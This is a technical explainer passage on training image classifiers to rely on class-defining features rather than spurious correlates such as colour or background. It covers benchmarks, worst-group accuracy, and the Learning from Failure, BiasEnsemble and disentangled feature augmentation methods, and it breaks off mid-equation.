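# Separating intrinsic from bias features to debias classifiers without bias labels

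## What are intrinsic and bias features, and why do classifiers confuse them?

Debiasing means training a classifier to base its predictions on the properties that define a class, rather than on properties that accompany the class in the training data. Training adjusts an image classifier's internal numbers until its predictions match the correct classes supplied with the pictures. If most of the birds in those pictures fly against a blue sky, the classifier can do well by detecting sky, but it will then miss birds on grass. One family of methods from the early 2020s trains two networks side by side, one to learn the defining properties and one to learn the accompanying ones, without labels for the accompanying properties.

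Coloured digits are the usual first example. Suppose 99 percent of the handwritten 0s in a training set are red, 99 percent of the 1s are green, and so on through ten digits and ten colours. A rule that uses only colour classifies 99 percent of the training images correctly. On new images in which every digit appears in every colour equally often, the same rule is right 10 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

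Training minimises a loss rather than counting correct answers. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. It is close to 0 when p is near 1 and grows large as p approaches 0. If the colour rule gives 0.99 to the digit that usually has the image's colour and splits the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other nine, its average loss on the training set is about 0.08, against 2.3 for a classifier that gives every digit a probability of 0.1. On the evenly coloured images, the rule's loss rises to about 6.1, because nine times in ten it gives the correct digit a probability of only about 0.001.

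### The vocabulary

An attribute is a property of an image, such as its colour. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) call an attribute intrinsic to a class if it defines membership, as shape does for digits, and a bias attribute if it only correlates with the class. Which attribute is intrinsic depends on the task. If the goal were to sort the same images by colour, colour would be the intrinsic attribute and digit shape would be the bias attribute.

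*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a dataset as biased if it has an attribute a, other than the class y, that a classifier could learn to predict from and for which H(y | a) ≈ 0. H is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the class that remains once one knows the attribute. If almost every red digit is a 0, knowing that a digit is red leaves almost no uncertainty about its class.

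A bias-aligned sample is one that the colour rule would classify correctly, and a bias-conflicting sample is one it would misclassify. In the example from *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022), most 0s are red, so a red 0 is bias-aligned and a yellow 0 is bias-conflicting. The conflict ratio is the share of bias-conflicting samples in the training set; the lower it is, the stronger the bias. A bias label is an annotation of a sample's bias attribute ("this digit is red"), as distinct from its class label ("this is a 0").

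An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers called the latent vector. A feature is the pattern that an attribute produces in those numbers. For each class, a linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers using learned weights, then converts the sums into probabilities. The methods that separate features use an intrinsic branch and a bias branch, each with its own encoder and classifier. Plain training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or "vanilla" training, uses a single network and minimises the average loss over all samples.

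### Why colour wins

A rule based on shape would also have a low training loss, and its loss would stay low on new images. But in the extreme case, where every 0 is red and no other digit is, nothing in the training data favours shape over colour. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls this underspecification, meaning that several attributes are each enough for perfect training accuracy and the data do not determine which one the classifier should use. Networks then tend to use the simpler attribute, and colour is simpler than shape in that a network with fewer parameters can fit it.

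A few conflicting samples give a network only a weak incentive to learn shape. In the worked example they add about 0.07 to the average loss, and a large network can remove that by memorising the images. How much shape the network learns depends on how many conflicting samples there are. Nam and colleagues tested plainly trained networks on digits with evenly distributed colours. A network trained on digits without the skew scored 96.41 percent. Accuracy was 77.63 percent when 5 percent of the training images conflicted, 62.29 at 2 percent, 50.34 at 1 percent and 35.34 at 0.5 percent. A rule based only on colour would have scored 10 percent, so even the last network had learned some shape. Networks usually learn a mixture of the two attributes, and accuracy on similarly skewed images does not reveal the proportions.

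### The datasets

Researchers test debiasing methods on a few datasets with a known skew. Colored MNIST is the set of coloured digits. Corrupted CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, degraded so that most images of one class share one corruption, such as frost, blur or pixelation. Both come in versions with conflict ratios of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 percent. Corrupted CIFAR-10 differs between papers. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses different corruptions and a different network from Nam and colleagues. At a conflict ratio of 0.5 percent, plain training scored 17.93 on Nam and colleagues' first set and 23.08 on Lee, Kim and colleagues' set.

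The other datasets use photographs with less artificial biases. Lee and colleagues selected the faces in BFFHQ so that most of the women are young (10 to 29) and most of the men are old (40 to 59). Age is the class and gender is the bias. Nam and colleagues built BAR (biased action recognition) from six actions that each have a typical place: climbing on a rock wall, diving underwater, fishing at the water's surface, racing on a paved track, throwing on a playing field and pole vaulting against the sky. Crowd workers sorted the pictures. Those in the typical place went into the training set and the rest into the test set, so the original BAR has no conflicting training images.

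*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. It also set the task of predicting whether hair is blond in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which blond men are rare.

| Dataset | Class | Bias attribute | Training images | Rare images among them |
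|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 55,000 | 249 to 2,449 conflicting |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object | corruption | about 45,000 | 228 to 2,242 conflicting |
| BFFHQ | age | gender | 19,200 | 96 conflicting |
| BAR | action | place | 1,941 | none by design |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |

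The first two rows use Lee and colleagues' versions of the datasets. Nam and colleagues trained on 60,000 digit images and 50,000 object images, and tested on 10,000 of each. The BFFHQ and BAR test sets are small, with 1,000 and 654 images.

Each image in UrbanCars is a composite of a car, a background and a second object. The class is the type of car, and the background and second object are both bias attributes. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), each agrees with the class with probability 0.95, independently of the other. Both therefore agree in about 90 percent of the training images, and both conflict in only one image in 400. The validation and test sets have 1,000 images each and cover the possible combinations.

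### Measuring failure

On test images with the same skew as the training set, the colour rule scores 99 percent. An unbiased test set removes the skew by including the same number of images for every pairing of class and bias attribute. With ten digits and ten colours, a tenth of those images are still aligned, and a biased classifier gets them right by using colour. The network of Nam and colleagues that scored 35.34 percent on the whole unbiased set scored 28.15 percent on the conflicting images alone, as expected if it got every aligned image right (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 28.15 ≈ 35.3).

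Aligned images matter much more when there are only two classes, because they make up half of an unbiased test set. A classifier that labeled every woman young and every man old would score 50 percent on an unbiased version of BFFHQ and zero on its conflicting images. For this reason, Lee and colleagues score BFFHQ on conflicting images only, and BAR's test set also contains only conflicting images. But a classifier that labeled every woman old and every man young would score 100 percent on BFFHQ's conflicting images. A high score there therefore does not prove that a classifier ignores gender, and its score on aligned images has to be checked as well.

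Worst-group accuracy covers both. It divides the test images into groups, one for each combination of class and bias attribute, and reports the lowest accuracy among them. Sagawa and colleagues found large gaps between this figure and the average under plain training:

- On Waterbirds, 97.3 percent on average and 60.0 on the worst group.
- On CelebA, 94.8 percent on average and 41.1 on the worst group.

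The same networks had fitted at least 99.9 percent of the training images in every group, so their training accuracy did not reveal the failure.

Average accuracy can stay high even when a classifier fails on a small group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes the common convention of weighting each group by its share of the training data. Blond men make up 0.85 percent of CelebA's training images, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

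With two bias attributes, as in UrbanCars, the groups need to cover every combination of both. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows for a simplified linear model that a remedy for one bias can make the classifier fail on images where only the other bias conflicts with the class, because the first bias favored the correct class and helped outweigh the other. In that model, the remedy never lowers accuracy on the worst of all the groups.

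Worst-group accuracy is noisy. Vitry and colleagues count 180 blond men in CelebA's test split, against 9,767 women who are not blond. With only 180 images, a score of around 40 percent has a standard error of almost 4 points from the choice of images alone. Training adds more variation. For plain training on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 percent, Li and colleagues report 37.9, and *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports 44.89 ± 5.3. Beating another paper's baseline by a few points is therefore very weak evidence that a method is better, and a fair comparison needs to test both methods under the same set-up.

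### What "without bias labels" covers

Methods that debias classifiers "without bias labels" still use class labels, and researchers still need bias labels on the test images to compute the scores above. Some of these methods also rely on prior knowledge about the bias. Lee and colleagues distinguish two earlier methods, HEX and ReBias, which need no annotation of individual images but assume that the bias lies in texture. Nam and colleagues don't specify a type of bias, but they acknowledge that their method also relies on a human knowing that the bias is of a kind that networks learn early.

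A method that trains without bias labels may still use them to choose its settings. Every method has settings that training does not determine, such as the learning rate, the weight of each term in the loss, and when to stop. Researchers normally train several versions and keep the one that does best on a validation set, which is a set of images held back for this purpose. If they compare versions by worst-group accuracy, someone has to label the bias attribute of the validation images. Using the test images to choose settings is worse, because the final score then no longer measures performance on unseen data. Mucsányi and colleagues call this information leakage.

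Choosing by ordinary validation accuracy avoids both problems but may well favour the most biased version. If the validation images have the same skew as the training images, the colour rule scores 99 percent on them. Li and colleagues accepted this risk on CelebA, where they picked the training epoch (one pass through the data) by validation accuracy without bias labels. They reported results on the test set and point out that Nam and colleagues had reported theirs on the validation set itself. Results are comparable when papers state separately whether they used labels in training and in validation. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* has one column for group labels in training and another for group labels in validation, and Alavi marks any result that used them for either.

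### What separation offers beyond reweighting

If conflicting samples teach a network shape, raising their weight in the loss or drawing them more often should help, but neither adds variety to the data. (Without bias labels, the method must first guess which samples conflict, for instance from the errors of a deliberately biased network.) At a conflict ratio of 1 percent, Colored MNIST has 491 conflicting digits, and repeating them doesn't show the network any new ways of writing a 7. Lee and colleagues found that variety helped more than repetition. They varied the pool from which they drew conflicting samples (the 5 percent or the 1 percent version of the dataset) and, separately, the share of such samples in each training batch of 256 images. On Colored MNIST, accuracy on the unbiased test set was 67.19 percent with the 1 percent pool and half of every batch conflicting, and 77.97 percent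 with the 5 percent pool and only two conflicting images per batch. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the corresponding accuracies were 33.08 and 36.66 percent.

The other 54,509 digits in the training set are aligned, and they include the thick, narrow, tilted and scribbled shapes that the few conflicting digits lack. Reweighting gives these images little weight because their colour is misleading. If an encoder could extract the shape of a red 0 without its colour, the network could learn shape from all of them. It could also combine that shape with another image's colour to make a new conflicting sample. The experiment does not show that such samples are as useful as real conflicting images, since its large pool consisted of real ones. It also leaves open whether an encoder can separate shape from colour when the two almost always occur together in its training data, and Lee and colleagues write that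 complete separation "remains challenging".

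## How can a network find the bias when nobody has labelled it?

To separate shape from colour, a method needs some way to identify images that conflict with the bias. The class labels don't help, because a red 0 and a yellow 0 are both labelled "0". Learning from Failure (LfF), a method by Nam and colleagues, instead uses the order in which a network learns. It relies on the easy-to-learn assumption that a network learns the bias attribute sooner than the intrinsic one. If that holds, the images the network still gets wrong early in training are mostly those that conflict with the bias.

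### Evidence that the bias comes first

The first LfF experiment swaps the class and the bias. With digit shape as the class and colour as the bias, skewing Colored MNIST to a conflict ratio of 1 percent cut accuracy from 96.41 to 50.34 percent. When Nam and colleagues made colour the class and digit shape the bias, the same skew cut accuracy only from 100 to 99.97 percent. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy at naming the object fell from 80.00 to 22.72 percent, while accuracy at naming the corruption fell only from 99.62 to 98.34 percent. The correlation was equally strong in both directions, so it cannot explain the large drops by itself. Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if it lowers accuracy on unbiased images and benign if it does not. They conclude that a bias is malignant only when it is easier to learn than the class.

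On its own, that conclusion is nearly circular, because the damage a bias does is also the only measure of how easy it is to learn. The loss curves provide a separate measure. With a malignant bias, the loss on aligned images dropped quickly to almost zero. The loss on conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only once the aligned loss was near zero. With a benign bias, the two curves were nearly indistinguishable.

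A network learning the colour rule should show this initial rise. An untrained network guessing among ten digits has a loss of about 2.3, whereas the colour rule has a loss of about 6.8 on a conflicting image. The later fall can come from learning shape, memorising individual images, or both.

In *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) repeated the swap on medical images. They took 5,000 pneumonia X-rays from one collection, MIMIC-CXR, and 5,000 healthy X-rays from another, NIH, then added 500 pneumonia X-rays from NIH and 500 healthy ones from MIMIC-CXR. They converted every image to JPEG so that the file format could not reveal the source. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned to recognise the collection instead, whereas one trained to recognise the collection showed almost no sign of using the disease.

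They measured the damage by AUC, the percent chance that a network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, where 50 is guessing. With plain training, the network scored 96.51 on aligned X-rays and 31.21 on conflicting ones. With only 50 conflicting X-rays per pairing instead of 500, its score on conflicting X-rays fell to 4.93, meaning it almost always ranked healthy patients from the "pneumonia" collection above sick patients from the "healthy" one.

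How easy an attribute is to learn is harder to control in an experiment. When Nam and colleagues strengthened the corruption in Corrupted CIFAR-10 in four steps, the accuracy of plain training fell from 35.37 to 22.72 percent. But stronger corruption also hides the object, so both attributes changed in difficulty at once. On Colored MNIST they varied how widely each colour scattered around its average, and accuracy stayed between 49.66 and 50.97 percent. Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) remarked in *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias* that the field lacked even a theoretical definition of "ease of learning".

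Two papers from 2026 make the idea precise for simplified models. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, in an approximation that suits very wide networks, that the bias feature grows faster at the start of training if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c.

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the bias feature and the intrinsic feature, and α is the share of samples in which the bias agrees with the class. At a conflict ratio of 1 percent, 2α − 1 is 0.98, so the bias feature wins if it is slightly stronger than the intrinsic feature. At 25 percent, 2α − 1 is 0.5, so the bias feature has to be twice as strong to win.

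*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a class defined by whether two inputs agree, so neither input alone is enough to identify it. A simpler shortcut competes with this feature during training and eventually suppresses it. Before such results, only experiments supported methods that depend on networks learning the bias first, and this is still true for photographs.

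### Training one network to be biased

LfF trains two complete networks side by side on the same batches. One is the bias branch. The other, the intrinsic branch, is the classifier that one keeps at the end. The bias branch has to stay biased throughout, whereas an ordinary network starts with colour and then moves on to shape. Nam and colleagues therefore trained it with generalised cross-entropy, a loss that Zhang and Sabuncu had proposed in 2018 for datasets with wrong labels. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the loss is

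(1 − p^q) / q,

with q above 0 and at most 1. As q approaches 0, it turns into the ordinary cross-entropy, −ln p.

The difference lies in the gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's weights θ, which determines how far a sample moves those weights. For ordinary cross-entropy (CE), the derivative is

∂CE/∂θ = −(1/p) ∂p/∂θ.

For generalised cross-entropy (GCE), it is

∂GCE/∂θ = −p^(q−1) ∂p/∂θ = p^q · ∂CE/∂θ.

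Each sample's gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. Nam and colleagues used q = 0.7, the value from the 2018 paper. A sample that the network classifies with p = 0.95 keeps 0.96 of its gradient, and one with p = 0.05 keeps 0.12.

Difficult samples still have more influence than easy ones at first. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the score of a sample's correct class has size 1 − p, so it is 19 times as large for the sample at 0.05 as for the one at 0.95. Under generalised cross-entropy, it is still about 2.4 times as large. But as the network learns the colour rule, p falls further for conflicting images. At p = 0.001 the gradient is only 0.008, about a sixth of its size at 0.95. Aligned images also outnumber conflicting ones by 99 to 1, so once the network begins to rely on colour, further training tends to strengthen that reliance.

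LfF's accuracy depended heavily on the loss used to train its bias branch. When Nam and colleagues replaced generalised cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy in that branch and left the rest of LfF unchanged, accuracy on Colored MNIST at a conflict ratio of 1 percent fell from 74.01 to 49.90 percent, no better than plain training. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 it fell from 41.37 to 25.15 percent. The training curves show why. A plainly trained network got about half of the conflicting digits right, so its errors are a poor guide to which digits conflict. The bias branch trained with generalised cross-entropy did little better than guessing on those digits.

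### Turning errors into weights

LfF trains the intrinsic branch with ordinary cross-entropy but multiplies each sample's loss by a weight, the relative difficulty:

CE_bias / (CE_intrinsic + CE_bias).

CE_bias and CE_intrinsic are the two branches' losses on that sample. Suppose the intrinsic branch gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 on each of two samples, for a loss of 0.69. If the bias branch gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on the first sample, its loss is 0.05 and the sample's weight is about 0.07. If it gives the correct class 0.05 on the second, its loss is 3.00 and the weight is about 0.81. The second sample, which is probably conflicting, counts almost twelve times as much as the first.

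LfF's results depended on its weighting rule as well as its biased network. RUBi, an earlier method, uses a biased model's output to mask the predictions of the model being trained. When Nam and colleagues replaced LfF's weights with that rule, accuracy on Colored MNIST was only 52.41 percent at a conflict ratio of 1 percent. They also compared LfF with Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which uses true bias labels to focus on the group with the highest loss. LfF scored slightly higher on Colored MNIST (74.01 to 71.33 percent) and much higher on Corrupted CIFAR-10 (41.37 to 32.11 percent).

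The advantage over true labels did not extend to the X-rays. With 50 conflicting images per pairing, Luo and colleagues report an AUC, averaged over aligned and conflicting images, of 51.98 for plain training, 70.94 for LfF and 79.74 for Group DRO, which uses true bias labels. LfF clearly found useful information about the bias, but true labels helped considerably more.

In practice, LfF smooths and rescales the losses before putting them into the formula. The loss on a single image can jump from one epoch to the next, so Nam and colleagues use a moving average with a decay of 0.7, which adds 0.3 of the new loss to 0.7 of the old average. If the old average is 0.1 and the new loss is 3.0, the average rises only to 0.97. As Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out, the implementation also divides each branch's loss by the highest loss in the same class, which puts the classes on a common scale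 and keeps a class with high losses throughout from taking most of the weight.

But the division also changes the weights. If the highest loss in a class is 6.0 for the bias branch and 1.5 for the intrinsic branch, the sample that had a weight of 0.81 drops to 0.52. One extreme image, perhaps a mislabelled one, is enough to set the scale for its whole class.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues propose a weight that needs neither adjustment:

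(1 − p_bias)^q,

where p_bias is the probability that the bias branch gives to the correct class. They adapted it from the focal loss, which object-detection researchers had introduced in 2017 to emphasise difficult examples. At q = 0.7 it mirrors generalised cross-entropy, giving 0.12 to a sample that the bias branch classifies at 0.95 and 0.96 to one at 0.05. Unlike relative difficulty, it does not depend on the intrinsic branch. Once both branches classify an aligned image at 0.95, its relative difficulty is back up to 0.5, while its focal weight stays at 0.12.

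To test the new weight, they trained their own model with each scheme in turn and measured accuracy on unbiased test sets:

| Conflict ratio | Colored MNIST, relative difficulty | Colored MNIST, focal weight | Corrupted CIFAR-10, relative difficulty | Corrupted CIFAR-10, focal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 64.17 | 71.63 | 24.59 | 27.30 |
| 1% | 74.22 | 80.03 | 31.64 | 35.17 |
| 2% | 79.38 | 83.80 | 38.22 | 43.66 |
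| 5% | 84.10 | 86.14 | 51.25 | 55.63 |
| 10% | 86.13 | 85.35 | 56.89 | 61.26 |
| 20% | 80.15 | 85.24 | 64.09 | 66.75 |

The focal weight did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and its results varied less between runs in all but one, Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 0.5 percent. Its simplicity is another good reason to prefer it. But both versions were tested in a model that also learns to reconstruct its input images, and this extra task seems to reduce accuracy. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 1 percent, LfF itself scored 39.39, higher than both versions. On Colored MNIST at 10 and 20 percent, plain training beat every debiasing method, probably because the bias was too weak for the network to learn it first.

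### Conflicting samples as noise in the bias branch

The bias branch trains on the whole dataset, including the conflicting images it is supposed to fail on. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) measured the harm by comparing LfF's bias branch with one trained on true bias labels. LfF's branch scored higher on unbiased images, which shows that it had learned some of the intrinsic attribute, which a bias branch should ignore. As a result, the gap in weight between conflicting and aligned images was smaller, and the intrinsic branch did worse.

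When a network is learning to read the digit from the colour, a yellow 0 in effect has the wrong label. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that, in a network trained on Colored MNIST with a high learning rate, a neuron's use of colour grew until a single large update reset it. The paper tentatively attributes such updates to errors on images whose colour conflicts with the digit.

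If conflicting images are the problem, removing them from the bias branch's training data should help. Lee, Park and colleagues tested this using the true bias labels before trying to do without them. They trained LfF's bias branch with ordinary cross-entropy and removed images from its training set only. The intrinsic branch scored 58.48 percent on Colored MNIST with the full set, and 81.58 percent after they removed 80 percent of the conflicting images. When they also removed 80 percent of the aligned images, the score fell to 63.21 percent. A good filter therefore has to remove most of the conflicting images without losing many aligned ones.

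Their filter, BiasEnsemble, works without bias labels:

1. Train five networks from different random starting points with generalised cross-entropy, for 1,000 steps each. (The main training takes 50,000.)
2. Let each network flag every training image whose correct class it gives a probability below 0.99.
3. Remove the images that at least three of the five networks flag, and train the bias branch on the rest.
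4. Train the intrinsic branch on all the images as before, with weights from the new bias branch.

The filter uses a vote of several networks because a bias such as gender shows in several features. On BFFHQ, one of the briefly trained networks relied mostly on the lips and hardly at all on the hair, while another concentrated on the eyebrows. The vote was also more reliable than a single network. On Colored MNIST, a single network kept 84 percent of the aligned images, with large variation between runs, whereas the vote of five kept 99.96 percent. But when Lee, Park and colleagues averaged five bias branches without removing any images, accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from LfF's 76.81 percent to 66.73 percent, because all five gradually learned the digits.

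The five extra networks add 5,000 training steps, so the fairest comparison is with LfF trained for 55,000 steps. The table shows this comparison at a conflict ratio of 1 percent, with counts of removed images calculated from the published percentages. Dogs & Cats is a set of pet photographs in which fur colour is the bias. This version of BAR includes 14 conflicting training images.

| Dataset | Aligned images removed | Conflicting images removed | LfF, equal training | LfF with BiasEnsemble |
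|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | about 22 of 54,509 | about 484 of 491 | 76.96 | 81.17 |
| BFFHQ | about 1,480 of 19,008 | about 145 of 192 | 70.70 | 75.08 |
| Dogs & Cats | about 920 of 8,037 | about 72 of 80 | 75.06 | 81.52 |
| BAR | about 28 of 1,761 | about 7 of 14 | 71.84 | 73.36 |

The gains range from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. The accuracies are optimistic for both methods because Lee, Park and colleagues report the best test accuracy in each run, which amounts to choosing the stopping point on the test images. They also tried a stricter filter on BFFHQ, which left only 2 percent of the conflicting images but discarded over 40 percent of the aligned ones. Accuracy was 70.00 percent instead of 75.08.

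Later methods still use a deliberately biased network but train it differently. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) trains it on synthetic biased images, so it cannot memorise the real conflicting ones. It then runs the network on the real training set, treats every error as a conflicting sample, and passes these pseudo-labels to Group DRO. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) uses a simpler method on CelebA, training a plain network for one epoch and taking its predictions as pseudo-labels.

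### When the flagged samples are not conflicting

An image can be difficult for reasons that have nothing to do with the bias. A badly written 7 in its usual colour may produce a high loss, and so may a red 0 that somebody labelled as a 4. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to work out how much an error reveals. Assume that a biased network misclassifies aligned samples with probability ε and conflicting samples with probability 1 − ε, and let ρ be the conflict ratio. The chance that a misclassified sample is a conflicting one is then

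ρ(1 − ε) / [ρ(1 − ε) + (1 − ρ)ε].

With ρ = 0.01, an error rate of 0.1 percent on aligned samples makes this chance 91 percent. An error rate of 1 percent makes it 50 percent, and 9 percent makes it about 9 percent. When conflicting samples are rare, even a low error rate on aligned samples can produce enough errors to outnumber them.

The BiasEnsemble counts show the same thing on photographs. About 96 percent of the images its filter removed from Colored MNIST were conflicting, compared with only about 9 percent on BFFHQ, where the rest were aligned faces. Accuracy still rose because the bias branch can do without some aligned faces. But a method that gave extra weight to every removed image would mostly emphasise unusual aligned faces, which in BFFHQ are young women and old men.

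A stricter cut-off flags fewer images, but a larger share of them are conflicting. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) measured this on a training set of 55,000 images with 249 conflicting ones. The strictest cut-off on the biased model's predictions flagged only about 28 images, all of them conflicting. At the loosest cut-off, fewer than 40 percent of the flagged images were conflicting. Without bias labels, nobody can compute these percentages on a new dataset, so the cut-off has to be chosen from experience with other data.

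Wrong labels are the most damaging case, because they produce high losses however well the bias branch has learned the bias. In *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, Ahn and Yun (2022) replaced 10 percent of the labels in several datasets with random ones. On Colored MNIST at a conflict ratio of 1 percent, this created almost 5,000 wrong labels, compared with roughly 540 conflicting images. Plain training scored 39.24 percent, LfF scored 29.87, and disentangled feature augmentation (DFA), the 2021 method of Lee, Kim and colleagues that builds on LfF's weights, scored 31.49. On BFFHQ, LfF scored 17 points below plain training. This happened because the weights of mislabelled aligned images overlapped with those of correctly labelled conflicting images.

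Just Train Twice, another method that relies on errors, did better. It trains one network, then trains a second with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. It reached 63.24 percent on the same version of Colored MNIST. But on Corrupted CIFAR-10, it too fell below plain training.

Cleaning the labels first does not solve the problem, because standard denoising methods treat difficult samples as suspect. When Ahn and Yun applied several of these methods, they lost many of the conflicting images along with nearly all the wrong labels. They instead score each image without using its given label. They train a biased network on the samples that look aligned and correctly labelled, then compute the entropy of its prediction for each image, −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. A red 0 labelled as a 4 has a high loss, but the network assigns a high probability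 to 0, so the entropy is low. Conflicting images had high entropy in their experiments.

Sampling images in proportion to this score, and training the final classifier with a loss that tolerates wrong labels, gave 91.81 percent accuracy on Colored MNIST. Accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 rose only from 25.43 to 26.05 percent. The score is also in tension with BiasEnsemble, which tries to make the network as biased as possible. A network that used only colour could be as confident about a yellow 0 as about a red one, and entropy would then not distinguish the two.

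Other methods share this weakness with LfF. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped labels in Waterbirds at random. Flipping 10 percent creates about 480 wrong labels, more than eight times the number of waterbirds on land. The worst-group accuracy of AFR, which retrains a network's last layer with more weight on high-loss samples, fell from 88.3 to 58.7 percent. Group DRO fell from 90.6 to 72.9 percent even though it had the true group of every training image, so better guesses about the bias would not be enough to prevent such drops.

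Jo and colleagues' method ignores the loss and gives weight to training images that resemble correctly labelled conflicting images of the same class. It still reached 85.3 percent with 30 percent of the labels flipped. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also handles wrong labels well, giving almost no weight to mislabelled samples from the rare groups. But both methods need a small set of images with bias labels, a requirement LfF was designed to avoid.

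Labelling errors in real datasets may also cluster in the rare groups, for instance if annotators are less sure about a waterbird in a forest. Jo and colleagues tested this case with a method that corrects each label by comparing the image with its nearest neighbours. As the share of wrong labels in the two rare groups of Waterbirds rose from 10 to 60 percent, the method's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1 to 7.5 percent. Ahn and Yun tested their entropy score, which needs no bias labels, only on wrong labels spread evenly over the dataset.

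## How do two encoders and feature swapping separate the two kinds of feature?

On Colored MNIST at a conflict ratio of 1 percent, Learning from Failure (LfF) learns shape mainly from about 500 conflicting digits. Disentangled feature augmentation (DFA), the method of Lee and colleagues, keeps LfF's biased network and weights but is also meant to learn shape from the 54,509 aligned digits. During training, DFA combines the intrinsic features of one image with the bias features of another. For example, the shape features of a red 0 and the color features of a green 1 can together stand in for a green 0.

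### Variety and repetition

The motivation was the experiment in which a few varied conflicting images taught a network more than many repeated ones. Lee and colleagues tested all four combinations of a small or large pool with 2 or 128 conflicting images per batch:

| Source of conflicting images | Conflicting images per batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% version | 2 | 49.91 | 23.98 |
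| 1% version | 128 | 67.19 | 33.08 |
| 5% version | 2 | 77.97 | 36.66 |
| 5% version | 128 | 83.77 | 46.99 |

With two conflicting images per batch, the larger pool raised accuracy by 28 points on the digits and 13 on the objects. Keeping the small pool and using 128 conflicting images per batch raised it by only 17 and 9 points.

Memorisation is the likely reason. When each batch contains 128 of 491 conflicting digits, each digit recurs about every four batches, compared with about every 1,200 batches when each batch contains two of 2,449. Memorisation can be fast even without such repetition. *Diffusing DeBias* reports that deliberately biased networks memorise the conflicting images within very few epochs.

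Repetition still helps, but how much depends on the dataset. Plain training scored 82.17 percent on the 5 percent version of Colored MNIST, where about 11 images in a batch conflict. Raising the number of conflicting images per batch to 128 added less than 2 points. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the same change raised accuracy from 39.42 to 46.99 percent. The 77.97 percent result is also the least stable of the four results on digits, with a standard deviation of 6 points over three runs.

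### Two encoders and a joined vector

DFA passes each image x through both encoders, which gives the intrinsic features z_i = E_i(x) and the bias features z_b = E_b(x). For the digits, each encoder is a small network with three hidden layers. For photographs it is a ResNet-18, a standard image network. DFA then joins the two lists of numbers into one:

z = [z_i; z_b].

The joined vector z has 32 numbers for a digit and 1,024 for a face, half from each encoder. Two linear classifiers, C_i and C_b, each take all of z as input and are trained to predict the class. C_b comes to rely on colour because its loss is LfF's generalised cross-entropy (GCE).

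For the first 10,000 iterations, meaning batches, DFA minimises

L_dis = W(z) · CE(C_i(z), y) + λ_dis · GCE(C_b(z), y).

Here y is the class label and W(z) is LfF's relative difficulty, which is high when C_b does badly on an image compared with C_i. The number λ_dis sets the weight of the bias branch's loss.

Because z joins the two vectors, C_i can lower its loss with useful information from either encoder. Ordinary training would therefore adjust E_b to supply shape to C_i, and E_i to supply colour to C_b, until both encoders captured both shape and colour. Lee and colleagues prevent this by blocking gradients. They treat z_b as constant when they compute the gradient of C_i's loss, so that loss changes only C_i and E_i. Likewise, C_b's loss changes only C_b and E_b.

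As a result, the two terms of L_dis train separate sets of weights, and λ_dis only scales the bias branch's gradients. This scaling has little effect because Lee and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Their values for λ_dis, 10 for the digits and 2 for the faces, therefore matter less than they seem to.

The blocked gradients protect the encoders but not the classifiers. C_i computes a score for each class c,

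s_c = w_c · z_i + v_c · z_b + b_c,

where w_c and v_c are learned weights and b_c is a constant. Nothing in L_dis keeps v_c at zero. The better E_b becomes at extracting colour, the more useful z_b is to C_i, since colour gives the right digit for 99 percent of the training images. The sample weights reduce this temptation by making aligned images count for less, but they do not remove it. Even if z_i held nothing but shape, C_i could still predict mostly from colour.

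### Swapping the bias features

After 10,000 iterations, DFA starts to shuffle the bias features within each batch. If z̃_b is the shuffled list, the new joined vector is

z_swap = [z_i; z̃_b],

and the loss on it is

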